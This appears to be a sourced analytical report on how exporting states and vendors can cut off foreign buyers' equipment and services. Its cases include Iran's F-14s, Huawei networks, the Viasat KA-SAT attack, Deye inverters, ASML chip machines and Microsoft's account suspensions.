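Iran used its F-14s throughout the eight-year war with Iraq, often as flying radar stations that guided other aircraft, although many Western analysts had expected the fleet to become useless quickly. In February 1985, six years into the embargo, 25 of them flew over Tehran in formation. That was about a third of the original fleet, and probably more than Iran could fly on an ordinary day. It still shows that a determined state with trained mechanics could keep a complex fighter flying without its maker's help.

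Iran kept its F-14s flying by stripping grounded jets for parts, smuggling in others and learning to make its own. When its long-range Phoenix missiles ran low, engineers tried fitting the jets with a ground-launched American missile, and Iran later built its own substitute. To keep parts from being smuggled to Iran, the United States shredded many of its own F-14s after retiring the type in 2006, and Congress banned the sale of surplus parts.

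Iran could repair its F-14s but could not keep them competitive with newer radars, missiles and stealth aircraft. In June 2025 Israel released footage of its strikes on F-14s parked on the ground in Iran. The embargo took decades to erode the jets' usefulness, and critics of the F-35 fear that a cutoff could do the same to that aircraft much faster. The F-14 did not depend on a mission data file from Florida or a global parts network, and a technician with a workshop could do more for it than for sealed modern electronics.

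### Has slow denial worked better than an instant switch would?

No exporting state is publicly known to have stopped a delivered combat aircraft with a remote switch. Slow denial does have a track record in aviation, but how well it worked depends on what the exporting state wanted. Fast measures did best when the aim was to extract a concession. Ukraine agreed to a ceasefire proposal within eight days of losing American intelligence, and the engine licences were up for negotiation again within weeks. Turkey, Russia and Iran, which faced slower measures, had time to adjust and did not concede.

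Slow denial has been more effective at limiting what an adversary can do. It kept F-35s out of Turkey, idled half of Russia's newest Airbuses and left Iran with fighters it could fly but not modernise. It also required little secrecy or engineering from the exporting states, since it needs no hidden function and works on aircraft sold decades ago. They can lift it in stages, as the United States did for Belavia.

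The advantage of a kill switch would be speed, which matters most when a friendly government falls and its weapons suddenly pass to an enemy, as in Iran. The drawbacks are greater when the buyer is an ally. Trevithick and Rogoway point out that grounding a customer's F-35s through the logistics network, if that is feasible, would breach contracts and could endanger the rest of the fleet. Mere suspicion of a kill switch also hurts vendors. In October 2026, after the dispute over Starlink's speed limits in Ukraine, the American software company Palantir felt obliged to promise that its AI system for NATO had no kill switch (Euronews' *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no ‘kill switch’ after Starlink row* (2026)).

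For most of the purposes in these cases, states have therefore had little to gain from a kill switch in the aircraft itself. A switch could help if the aircraft suddenly changed owners, but it would also create a risk for the exporter's own forces. The US Navy flew the F-14 for 27 years after the Iranian revolution, and anyone who discovered a function that could ground Iran's jets would have had a reason to look for the same weakness in American ones.

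## What can vendors do to telecom networks, solar inverters and buses abroad?

Mobile networks, solar inverters and electric buses often stay connected to their vendors for as long as they run, unlike fighter aircraft, which can fly without contacting their maker. A vendor could stop many of them within minutes. In the clearest case, the Chinese inverter maker Deye blocked its own products in 2024 after a dispute over sales rights. The most damaging shutdown came in 2022, when an intruder attacked the KA-SAT satellite network.

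### Why these products have a management system

A national mobile network has tens of thousands of base stations, the radio units that phones connect to. Engineers can't drive to each one to fix a fault, so the operator uses the vendor's software to install updates, change settings and restart equipment from a control room. The same software helps vendors bill for extra capacity, which they sell as a software licence that unlocks hardware already on the mast. The vendor's staff normally log in when the operator asks for help, but some operators hire the vendor to run the whole network.

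An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Its maker collects data on output, diagnoses faults and sends new software, usually through the owner's internet connection. Makers of electric buses do much the same for batteries and other systems through a SIM card in the vehicle.

Anyone who controls such a channel can stop the equipment in several ways. A command to switch off is the easiest to reverse. Changing a setting can be harder to notice. For example, an inverter has to disconnect when the grid's voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range, so narrowing that range can make it disconnect needlessly. Corrupting the software does the most lasting damage, because a device that cannot start cannot download a repair, and a technician may have to visit every one.

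### The case against Huawei

Huawei, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of telecom equipment. The main argument against it is that the Chinese government could order it to misuse its updates or support access to spy on or disable a foreign network. Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations must support the state's intelligence work. Huawei says it would not comply and has published a legal opinion that Chinese law does not oblige it to install back doors. Critics reply that no Chinese company could resist such an order in court.

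Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, tested this argument by imagining itself in the Chinese government's position. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official there, wrote in 2020 that his team had asked what it could do with legal power over a 5G supplier and whether anyone could stop it. The team then looked for safeguards that would let Australia use such a supplier and found none it considered sufficient. The exercise tested capability, so its result did not depend on whether Huawei had ever done anything wrong.

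From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, inspected Huawei's source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by British officials oversaw it. In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. Inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running on British networks. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. In Germany, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency said in 2018 that he had seen no proof of Huawei spying.

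These findings support each side's case less than it hoped. Poor engineering gives any hacker a way in, whether or not Beijing is involved. Inspecting the current code also cannot show that a later update will be safe, and updates are what worry Huawei's critics most. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing former officials, that Chinese spies had used a Huawei update in 2012 to record traffic on an Australian network, and that the malicious code had deleted itself after a few days. Huawei rejected the report. If the report is true, it is a case of an update being misused for spying, supported by the second grade of evidence.

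There is no publicly documented case of Huawei, or any other vendor, deliberately shutting down a foreign customer's mobile network, but Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, has caused outages abroad by accident. On 6 December 2018 a digital certificate expired in software it had supplied for the core of several mobile networks. Up to 32 million people using the British operator O2's network lost mobile data for most of a day, and SoftBank's customers in Japan lost service for several hours. Ericsson admitted that the expired certificate was the cause. Although nobody intended it, the certificate worked like a licence that has to be renewed, and its expiry disrupted networks on two continents without anyone sending a command.

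### Russian networks after Ericsson and Nokia left

Ericsson and its Finnish competitor Nokia had a far better reason to disable a customer's network in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Together they had supplied close to half of Russia's base stations. Both then stopped deliveries and announced in April that they were suspending business or leaving.

Neither vendor is known to have switched anything off. Nokia said that while it withdrew it would try to provide the support needed to keep the networks running, and that it was applying for sanctions licences to do so. Support was then denied, after a long period of notice. In December 2022 telecom executives told Reuters that they expected slower downloads, more dropped calls and longer outages as operators ran out of spare parts and could no longer patch their software.

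The networks held up better than that. Operators had stocks of parts, could buy Chinese and second-hand equipment, and began to order Russian-made base stations. The networks were still working in 2025, when Russian officials were ordering mobile internet shut off in one region after another to hinder Ukrainian drones. Those shutdowns also make it hard to tell how much the loss of vendor support has slowed the networks.

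The episode is the closest thing to a test of the fears about Huawei, and it gives them limited support. Two vendors whose home governments were openly hostile to Russia left its networks running through a major war. The sanctions restricted what they could supply but did not require them to disable what they had already sold. Millions of civilians and the emergency services also depended on the networks. Beijing might weigh the harm of cutting people off differently, especially if it were fighting in the war itself, which Sweden and Finland were not.

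### How an intruder used Viasat's management network

The attack on KA-SAT needed no decision by the vendor. It began at a management centre in Turin the afternoon before the invasion. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* gives the fullest timeline, based on a talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, and an official of the US National Security Agency. At about 5 p.m. on 23 February, the hackers tried to log in to the administrators' VPN and got in after several failures. They reached servers that showed how many modems were online, and a few hours later they got into another server that delivered software to the modems.

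According to Viasat, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic at 03:02 UTC on 24 February, which made it hard for others to stay connected. As staff forced these modems offline, new ones took their place. The mass disconnection began at about 04:15, some 12 hours after the first login attempts. The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, and thousands never returned to service. Colaluca said that when Viasat contained the flood, the attackers began targeting particular terminals to keep them offline.

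The security researcher who writes as Reversemode (2022) independently confirmed part of this. He copied the memory of an attacked modem and of a working one, and found that the attacked modem's memory had been overwritten with a destructive pattern.

Viasat has given conflicting accounts of how the attackers delivered the destructive program. In March 2022 it said it had no evidence that they had used its normal process for distributing software, but Colaluca later said they had delivered the program through the update server. If he is right, the attackers used the same channel that vendors need to repair their products. He also said that Viasat still did not know how they had got into the VPN and had considered whether an insider was involved.

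Only several thousand of the customers who lost service were in Ukraine. The best-known victims elsewhere were the operators of 5,800 Enercon wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but Enercon did not reconnect 95% of them until mid-April. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm relied on its service.

American and European officials concluded that Russia had meant to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and army. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, records that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. The timing makes the attribution persuasive, but the military benefit to Russia is much less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but later explained that the army had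 used satellite links mainly as a backup.

### Did American routers fail on command in Iran?

Iran made a similar accusation in 2026, but against the vendors' own country and with far less evidence. American and Israeli strikes on Iran had begun on 28 February. In mid-April the Iranian news agency Fars reported that a "significant" amount of American-made communications equipment had suddenly stopped working during an attack on Isfahan province. Fars did not specify which attack, according to Arab Times' *Iran Says U.S.-Made Network Devices Failed Simultaneously During Attack* (2026).

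Iranian state media named the American vendors Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, and the Latvian company MikroTik. State media argued that these companies' devices had failed while Iran was cut off from the global internet, so someone must have planted the means of disabling them in advance. In *Iran claims US botnets or backdoors disabled routers*, Thubron describes two versions of the theory: malicious code set to run at a fixed time, and a network of already infected devices that the attackers activated during the strikes.

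Both are technically possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed American intelligence intercepting Cisco routers in transit and fitting them with surveillance implants, without the company's cooperation. The United States has confirmed that it disrupted Iranian communications before the strikes, but it has not addressed the claim about routers. The blackout is weaker evidence than Iran suggests, because the country was not completely cut off. The Tom's Hardware article *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes* puts connectivity at about 1% of its pre-war level, and the authorities were still giving selected users access, so an attacker could have had a way in. Power cuts or an ordinary intrusion from inside the country could also make routers restart.

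Iran is well placed to check whether hidden functions disabled the routers, because it has the failed devices and outside experts could copy their memory, as Reversemode did with the Viasat modem. Neither Thubron nor Tom's Hardware reports any such examination. The claim belongs in the lowest grade of evidence, and nothing published suggests that a vendor took part. Chinese state media still promoted the story as proof that American equipment is the real danger.

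### The Deye inverters that stopped working

On 15 November 2024, Deye-branded solar inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message that their use there was not permitted. Inverters that Deye makes for Sol-Ark, an American company that sells them under its own name, kept working. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that Sol-Ark has held exclusive rights to the American market since 2018. Other sellers had imported Deye-branded units anyway, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce its rights.

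Deye gave a different reason, telling heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its contracts barred distributors from selling products in the United States that were not certified to UL, the American safety standard. The inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and the warning appears automatically if the check fails. Deye denied that it had "remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way".

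The denial relies on a narrow definition of remote control. An inverter that stops because its maker has not authorised it for a country has been geofenced, whether or not an employee sent a command that day. Safety doesn't fully explain the shutdowns either. An American standard doesn't explain why the on-screen message also listed Pakistan and Britain as forbidden, and Deye did not say why working inverters failed the check in the same week. The commercial explanation fits better, though nobody has published an instruction that proves it. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered the affected households replacements at a reduced price.

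Deye said that "a few" inverters stopped, all of them in the United States. Reuters could not establish the number or the extent of any disruption to the grid, according to the copy of its report in thinc.blog's *Did China Build “Kill Switches” into Solar Devices?* (2025). Reuters' sources said that the shutdown led to a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, but BornCity reports that the fight over exclusive rights came first. Both accounts could be right if an earlier complaint about unauthorised sellers turned into a dispute about the shutdown.

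Users also reported dead inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama, which suggests that Deye kept poor records of where its products belonged. A German with a house in Costa Rica commented under BornCity's article that he had gone 16 days without power or running water before Deye gave him an unlock code. This is a single unverified comment, but it describes the kind of owner a geofence harms most, someone off the grid who had bought a European model without knowingly breaking any rule.

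BornCity understood that inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. Disconnecting them is therefore the obvious defence, but it can be difficult to keep them disconnected. In Germany, Deye had sold small balcony inverters without a safety relay that the rules required, and later offered the missing part free. Some owners didn't fit it and blocked Deye's update servers in their routers. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that the updates then apparently arrived from other addresses, and that inverters without the relay stopped feeding in power. Deye was enforcing a legitimate safety rule, but it did so by bypassing its customers' blocks.

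The evidence for the block is in the top grade because Deye acknowledged the mechanism. The motive is less well supported, and no government is known to have been involved.

### The radios nobody had listed

Six months later, two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that American experts had taken Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of them said the experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually install firewalls to prevent direct contact between their inverters and China, but a hidden radio could bypass them.

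The sources named no manufacturer and gave no count. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". Garikoitz Sarriegi, an engineer at the solar testing company Kiwa PI Berlin, told pv magazine that readers should be skeptical of it. Undocumented components found separately in Denmark seemed at first to support the article, but a Danish trade group soon said that the discovery did not involve solar equipment.

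The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Its report, dated 20 January 2026, found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences unintentional. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), such differences can arise because documents often list only the communication features that are switched on. A manufacturer that fits the same circuit board to several models could easily leave an unused radio off the list.

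The inspection greatly weakens the original claim but does not disprove it. Thirty inverters are a tiny sample, and it is unclear whether they included the ones the anonymous sources described. Groom's Reuters report on the findings mentions only inverters, so the claim about batteries remains publicly untested.

A vendor could reach most household inverters without a secret radio, because their owners have already connected them to its servers. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. That is plausible, because operators of the continental grid keep about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of power stations. The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that Chinese-made inverters handle more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. On a sunny day, less than 2% of that would be enough to cause such disruption.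 The council represents Chinese manufacturers' competitors, but even if its estimate were several times too high, a small share of the capacity would still be enough.

An intruder could target the same servers. *60 Hurts per Second*, by researchers at the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws they found in management platforms run by Deye and another Chinese company, Solarman. The platforms together covered about 195 gigawatts worldwide. The Department of Energy pointed out that manipulating many sites at once is harder than manipulating one. Manipulating many is easiest when a single platform manages them all.

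### Ruter's buses in the mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, examined the communications of two electric buses to find out what its bus suppliers could do remotely. It ran the tests inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

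The cameras on both buses had no internet connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that VDL could not update its bus over the air, while Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Testers also found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and its provider fixed them.

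The Associated Press report in Newsday was less careful, opening with the statement that the test had shown the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off. Ruter described an access route and what someone might do with it, but did not report that anybody had stopped a bus remotely or that Yutong had ever tried to. The test also compared a new bus with a three-year-old one, so it could not show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that Mercedes also offers over-the-air updates on a new model.

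Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said that nothing physically connects the communications unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that it installs updates only with the operator's approval. That contradicts Ruter on the power supply, and shutting that down would stop a bus even if its steering were protected. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, reports that a British investigation agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was possible but found no evidence that anyone had done it. The capability therefore belongs in the third grade, shown technically but never used, though the maker disputes this.

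Bus-News reports that all of the bus's outside contact went through one point, so Ruter could easily cut it off by removing the SIM card. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus. Singapore's 20 Yutong buses had no over-the-air function, so a technician had to plug in a cable to update them. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as manufacturers add driver assistance and connect more of a bus's systems to one another.

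### Why capability does not settle intent

An honest vendor's product would have the same update channel as a hostile vendor's, so taking the product apart can't show which kind of vendor made it. Evidence of intent has to come from an order, a leaked plan or a pattern of use. No one has published such evidence for Yutong or for the inverter makers accused in 2025. For Deye there is a pattern of use, which suggests a commercial motive.

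A clean record is only modestly reassuring, because a government planning to switch off another country's power in a war would gain nothing by doing it early. The first use would prompt every other customer to disconnect. Disabling equipment would also hurt the vendor. Yutong has about 110,000 buses in some 130 countries, and stopping the ones in Oslo would put the rest of that business at risk. Yutong therefore has a strong reason to resist a frivolous order, though it probably lacks the power to resist a serious one.

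The evidence about what states intend is better than the evidence about what vendors do. Western intelligence agencies attribute the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign to the Chinese state and say that it targeted critical infrastructure. Beijing denies it. The hackers broke into other companies' equipment, much of it American, just as the KA-SAT attackers used the network of a company that had no dispute with its customers. A buyer who replaces a Chinese inverter with a European one gets a vendor outside Beijing's legal authority, but an intruder can still take over that vendor's servers.

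## When have governments used vendors of chipmaking tools and software to cut off customers?

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department made the three leading suppliers of chip design software stop serving China, then let them resume in July after a trade deal. No other government is known to have used technology vendors so openly against foreign customers. Sanctions also led Microsoft to cut off an Indian oil refiner and, by most accounts, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The most famous case in chipmaking is a reported ability to shut off machines in Taiwan remotely, which nobody is known to have used.

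### How a government can make a vendor act

Export licensing is usually the slowest way for a government to cut off a customer. A vendor often needs a licence for spare parts and technical help as well as for the machine, so a government can reduce support by refusing a new licence or letting an old one lapse. Dassen and Klever (2024), a Dutch member of parliament and the trade minister, discussed in a written exchange, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, whether the Netherlands would stop renewing licences for parts for ASML machines in China. The customer notices a refusal only when the current licence ends or a part fails. The exporter can object and go to court, but the foreign customer is usually not involved in the application.

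A direct order is much faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for certain products or customers. The letter binds the company at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. American law also exempts most export-control decisions from the court review that applies to other agencies, so a foreign customer has almost no legal way to challenge one.

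Sanctions prohibit dealings with a named person or company. They too apply at once, but each vendor has to work out which of its services the ban covers. The target can ask the EU's General Court to annul a European listing, or petition the US Treasury to lift an American one. Either process can take a year or more, and the ban normally stays in force until it ends.

Informal pressure takes effect only once the vendor or its government gives in, and it leaves the customer with no formal decision to appeal. American officials asked ASML to cancel some scheduled shipments to China before a Dutch export ban took effect in January 2024, according to a Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post. That April, Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the ban.

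### The remote shut-off for machines in Taiwan

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. TSMC is the biggest buyer and the main reason Taiwan produces around 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

In Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), anonymous sources said American officials had raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two of them said that when the Dutch government met ASML about the threat, the company assured officials it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

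The machines need regular servicing and updates, which ASML could use to force a shut-off, according to the same TechCentral report. They also stop working quickly without ASML's spare parts. An invader who blocked the shut-off signal would therefore still lose support from the only company that makes the machines.

The evidence is in the second grade, reported by sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable", but that would also be true if the machines ran out of parts. The Bangkok Post's version of the story opens by claiming that "plans are in place", while Bloomberg's own version says only that the companies "have ways" to disable the machines. The difference matters because nobody has said publicly who would give the order, what would trigger it or whether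 TSMC could refuse.

TSMC might well be willing to accept a shut-off. Liu's remark suggests that the company sees an unusable factory as a deterrent, and its own staff do some of the maintenance under joint service contracts, so they could probably disable the machines themselves. The shut-off would therefore be more like a dealer locking its own looted tractors than a vendor acting against a customer. A mistake would do far more harm, though, because a shutdown on a false alarm could interrupt much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

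### Servicing the machines China already owns

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell EUV machines to China, but Chinese chipmakers own many of its older models. Biden's officials asked the Dutch to stop servicing those machines. Two years later, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would force them to stop.

In *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, a set of answers to parliament, Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) explains that under the MATCH Act, companies might need a licence to maintain machines they had already delivered, and officials would refuse it by default. If allies did not adopt matching controls within set periods, the United States could itself restrict exports from their territory. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, lists repairs, software updates and training among the services at stake, and puts China's expected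 share of ASML's 2026 revenue at roughly 20%.

The Dutch government shares some of Washington's security concerns but objects to American law applying in the Netherlands. Under EU rules, it judges each licence application on its merits and does not single out countries. The minister raised these objections with the US commerce secretary and members of Congress in June, according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The bill was still a proposal in early December, when Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

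CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that an abrupt end to ASML's servicing would reduce output at China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, and add to pressure on memory prices worldwide. A law banning this servicing could also put ASML in conflict with Chinese law. Sjoerdsma notes that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against such foreign laws, and that Beijing has announced a list of foreign organisations that help implement those laws.

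### The chip design software ban

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and check a chip's circuits. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supply more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). BIS sent Cadence an is-informed letter dated 23 May 2025, and Synopsys received one on 29 May.

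According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Cadence disclosed that its letter from BIS required a licence to supply EDA software or technology if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. But because the rule applied to any party in China, it would also have covered the Chinese offices of foreign companies with no military business.

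The vendors suspended sales and access to their technology in China, according to Caixin Global (2025). Customers with valid licence keys could probably have kept working, though without updates or help, because chip designers usually run their design software on their own servers with keys that last for a fixed term. A longer ban would have worked like a refusal to renew licences, with each customer losing its tools when its keys expired.

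Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports, which Washington saw as breaching the spirit of a truce reached in Geneva. Talks in London in early June did not immediately end the ban. On 27 June China's commerce ministry announced a framework in which China would review export applications and the United States would cancel restrictions. BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Cadence's letter was dated 40 days earlier, and Synopsys had received its letter 34 days earlier.

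Synopsys (2025) announced the same day that it was working to restore access. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence told investors it was doing so too. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* cites a Bloomberg report that Siemens had restored full access. The letters and their withdrawal are in the top grade of evidence because the companies disclosed them.

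The official justification is hard to reconcile with how the ban ended. BIS dropped the restriction completely, even though the trade framework did nothing to make Chinese military use of the software less likely. Whatever BIS believed in May, the administration used the ban as a bargaining tool, as it did with the engine licences for China's C919 airliner.

### Microsoft and the prosecutor's email

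On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigation of Israel. The order barred American companies from providing services to Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). The New York Times (2025) also reported that Microsoft had suspended the account.

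Microsoft (2025) said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both statements can be true if the court kept its service and one user lost an account. Microsoft did not say in either statement who disconnected Khan. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial in June, but the dispute over who had disconnected Khan continued, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

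Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British members of parliament a more definite answer in February 2026. He said the decision was the court's and not Microsoft's, because customers switch their own users on and off, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of an article in The Register, reports that Microsoft then apologised and asked for the record to be corrected, but maintains that the court made the decisions about access.

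The two versions are closer than they look, because Microsoft may have told the court that it could not lawfully serve Khan, leaving the court to choose between closing one account and risking the rest of its Microsoft service. In that case the court may have closed the account itself, but only because of an American order to its vendor. The disconnection is in the top grade of evidence, while the claim that Microsoft carried it out is in the second.

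### Nayara's week without Outlook

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar, in western India, that can process 400,000 barrels a day. The company has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Russia's state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, which the EU sanctioned on 18 July 2025.

Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", as quoted in The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara switched to the Indian provider Rediff for email and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. According to Outlook Business, Nayara argued that Microsoft had suspended the services without notice and without any basis in Indian or American law.

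Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services just before the hearing on 30 July. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025) reports that the court then disposed of the case in Nayara's favour. The judges therefore probably never had to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services, although the headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) suggests a judgment on the merits.

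Microsoft very likely went further than the law required. EU sanctions apply to European companies and to business done in Europe, but Microsoft is American and its customer was Indian. Microsoft may have worried about its European subsidiaries or data centres. But it restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, so it had either found a lawful way to continue or never needed to stop.

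The damage is easy to exaggerate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes Nayara's cut in refinery output to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara called the services critical when it sued, but once they were restored, it said its business had not been disrupted.

### Microsoft's own decision on an Israeli unit

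In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to a foreign military without any government order. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft opened a review and found evidence that supported parts of the report. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft relied legally on its terms of service, which do not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

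The unit had about seven weeks' warning. It appears to have moved the calls out of a Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli military officials quoted in Lawfare said the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, so it suffered no damage. The officials had an incentive to deny any damage, but the early move makes their account plausible.

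Microsoft did not reverse its decision. It finished its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its factual findings and promised tighter controls on work with national security agencies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The evidence for the shutdown is in the top grade. The shutdown probably ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself.

### Israel's limits on Pegasus

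Israel has used its power over a vendor to decide whom foreign spies may target. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which breaks into mobile phones, and needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry to export it. The New York Times' *Israel Blocked Sale of Pegasus Spyware to Ukraine and Estonia* (2022) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Israel had refused to let Ukraine or Estonia use Pegasus against Russian phone numbers because it feared harming its relations with Moscow.

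Estonia opened negotiations in 2018 and had already made a large down payment on a $30 million system, eesti.ca reports. Israel at first approved the sale, apparently unaware that Russian phones were the target. The Times described a later bar on Russian numbers, but The Times of Israel's *Fearing Russian response, Israel reportedly refused Ukraine requests for NSO spyware* cites a Guardian report that NSO withdrew from the whole deal after several months. The case is in the second grade because Israel's defence ministry has said only that its export decisions take "security and strategic considerations" into account.

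A ban on targeting Russian numbers is an unusual geofence because it depends on the target's phone number, not the location of the equipment. It would protect a Russian diplomat using a Russian number in Tallinn but not a Russian agent using an Estonian one. Israel could also make an exception for a favoured customer. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Israel first banned NSO from letting Pegasus target American numbers, then approved an exception after the FBI acquired the software.

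### Who started each cut-off, and did vendors go too far?

| Case | Who started it | Main purpose | How long it lasted | Did the vendor exceed the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines in Taiwan | American officials raised the concern | Safeguard | Never used | Not tested |
| Chip design software | US Commerce Department | Bargaining tool, officially a safeguard | 34 to 40 days | No clear sign of it |
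| ICC prosecutor's email | US president | Punishment | No known restoration | Disputed |
| Nayara | EU sanctions, as Microsoft read them | Punishment | Days | Very likely |
| Israeli military unit | Microsoft | Enforcing its terms of service | No known reversal | No law required a cut-off |
| Pegasus in Estonia | Israeli defence ministry | Safeguard for relations with Russia | Unknown | No sign of it |

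Vendors had the least room to overreact when the order was specific. BIS told the software companies which products and country its order covered, and they could resume as soon as it withdrew the letters. In the Nayara case, the EU left Microsoft to work out what the sanctions covered, and Microsoft chose the safest reading for itself, as Adobe had in Venezuela.

Nayara sued in a country where Microsoft has a large business, which gave Microsoft more to lose by overreacting to the sanctions. Nayara got its service back within days, much sooner than it probably would have by challenging the sanctions themselves. Chinese chip designers had no comparable court to turn to and depended on their government having something to trade. Khan, whose employer has no territory or market of its own, had neither kind of leverage.

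Milward told the British committee that Microsoft's contracts now commit it to defending government customers in American courts if necessary. That would help most if a judge suspended the order while the case was heard. Otherwise Microsoft would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the customer could be offline until the case ended.

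## How do buyers respond when a foreign vendor can switch off what they bought?

Most buyers complain when they worry that a foreign vendor could cut them off, but they keep buying. Those who leave usually have a substitute nearly as good, or a government that forces them to switch. Many of the rest try to limit the damage with spare parts, offline systems or better contracts, but few of these measures have been tested by a real cut-off.

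### The commitment problem

A seller cannot easily prove that its product has no hidden switch. An inspector may miss one, and Huawei's critics point out that a later update could add one.

Proving that nobody will ever use a switch or withhold support is even harder, because the seller's interests change after the sale. A promise of reliable service helps win the order, but ten years later, during a dispute, the seller's government may have more to gain from breaking that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is not credible when whoever makes it may later have good reason to break it. Even a sincere vendor has this problem if its government can order it to break its word.

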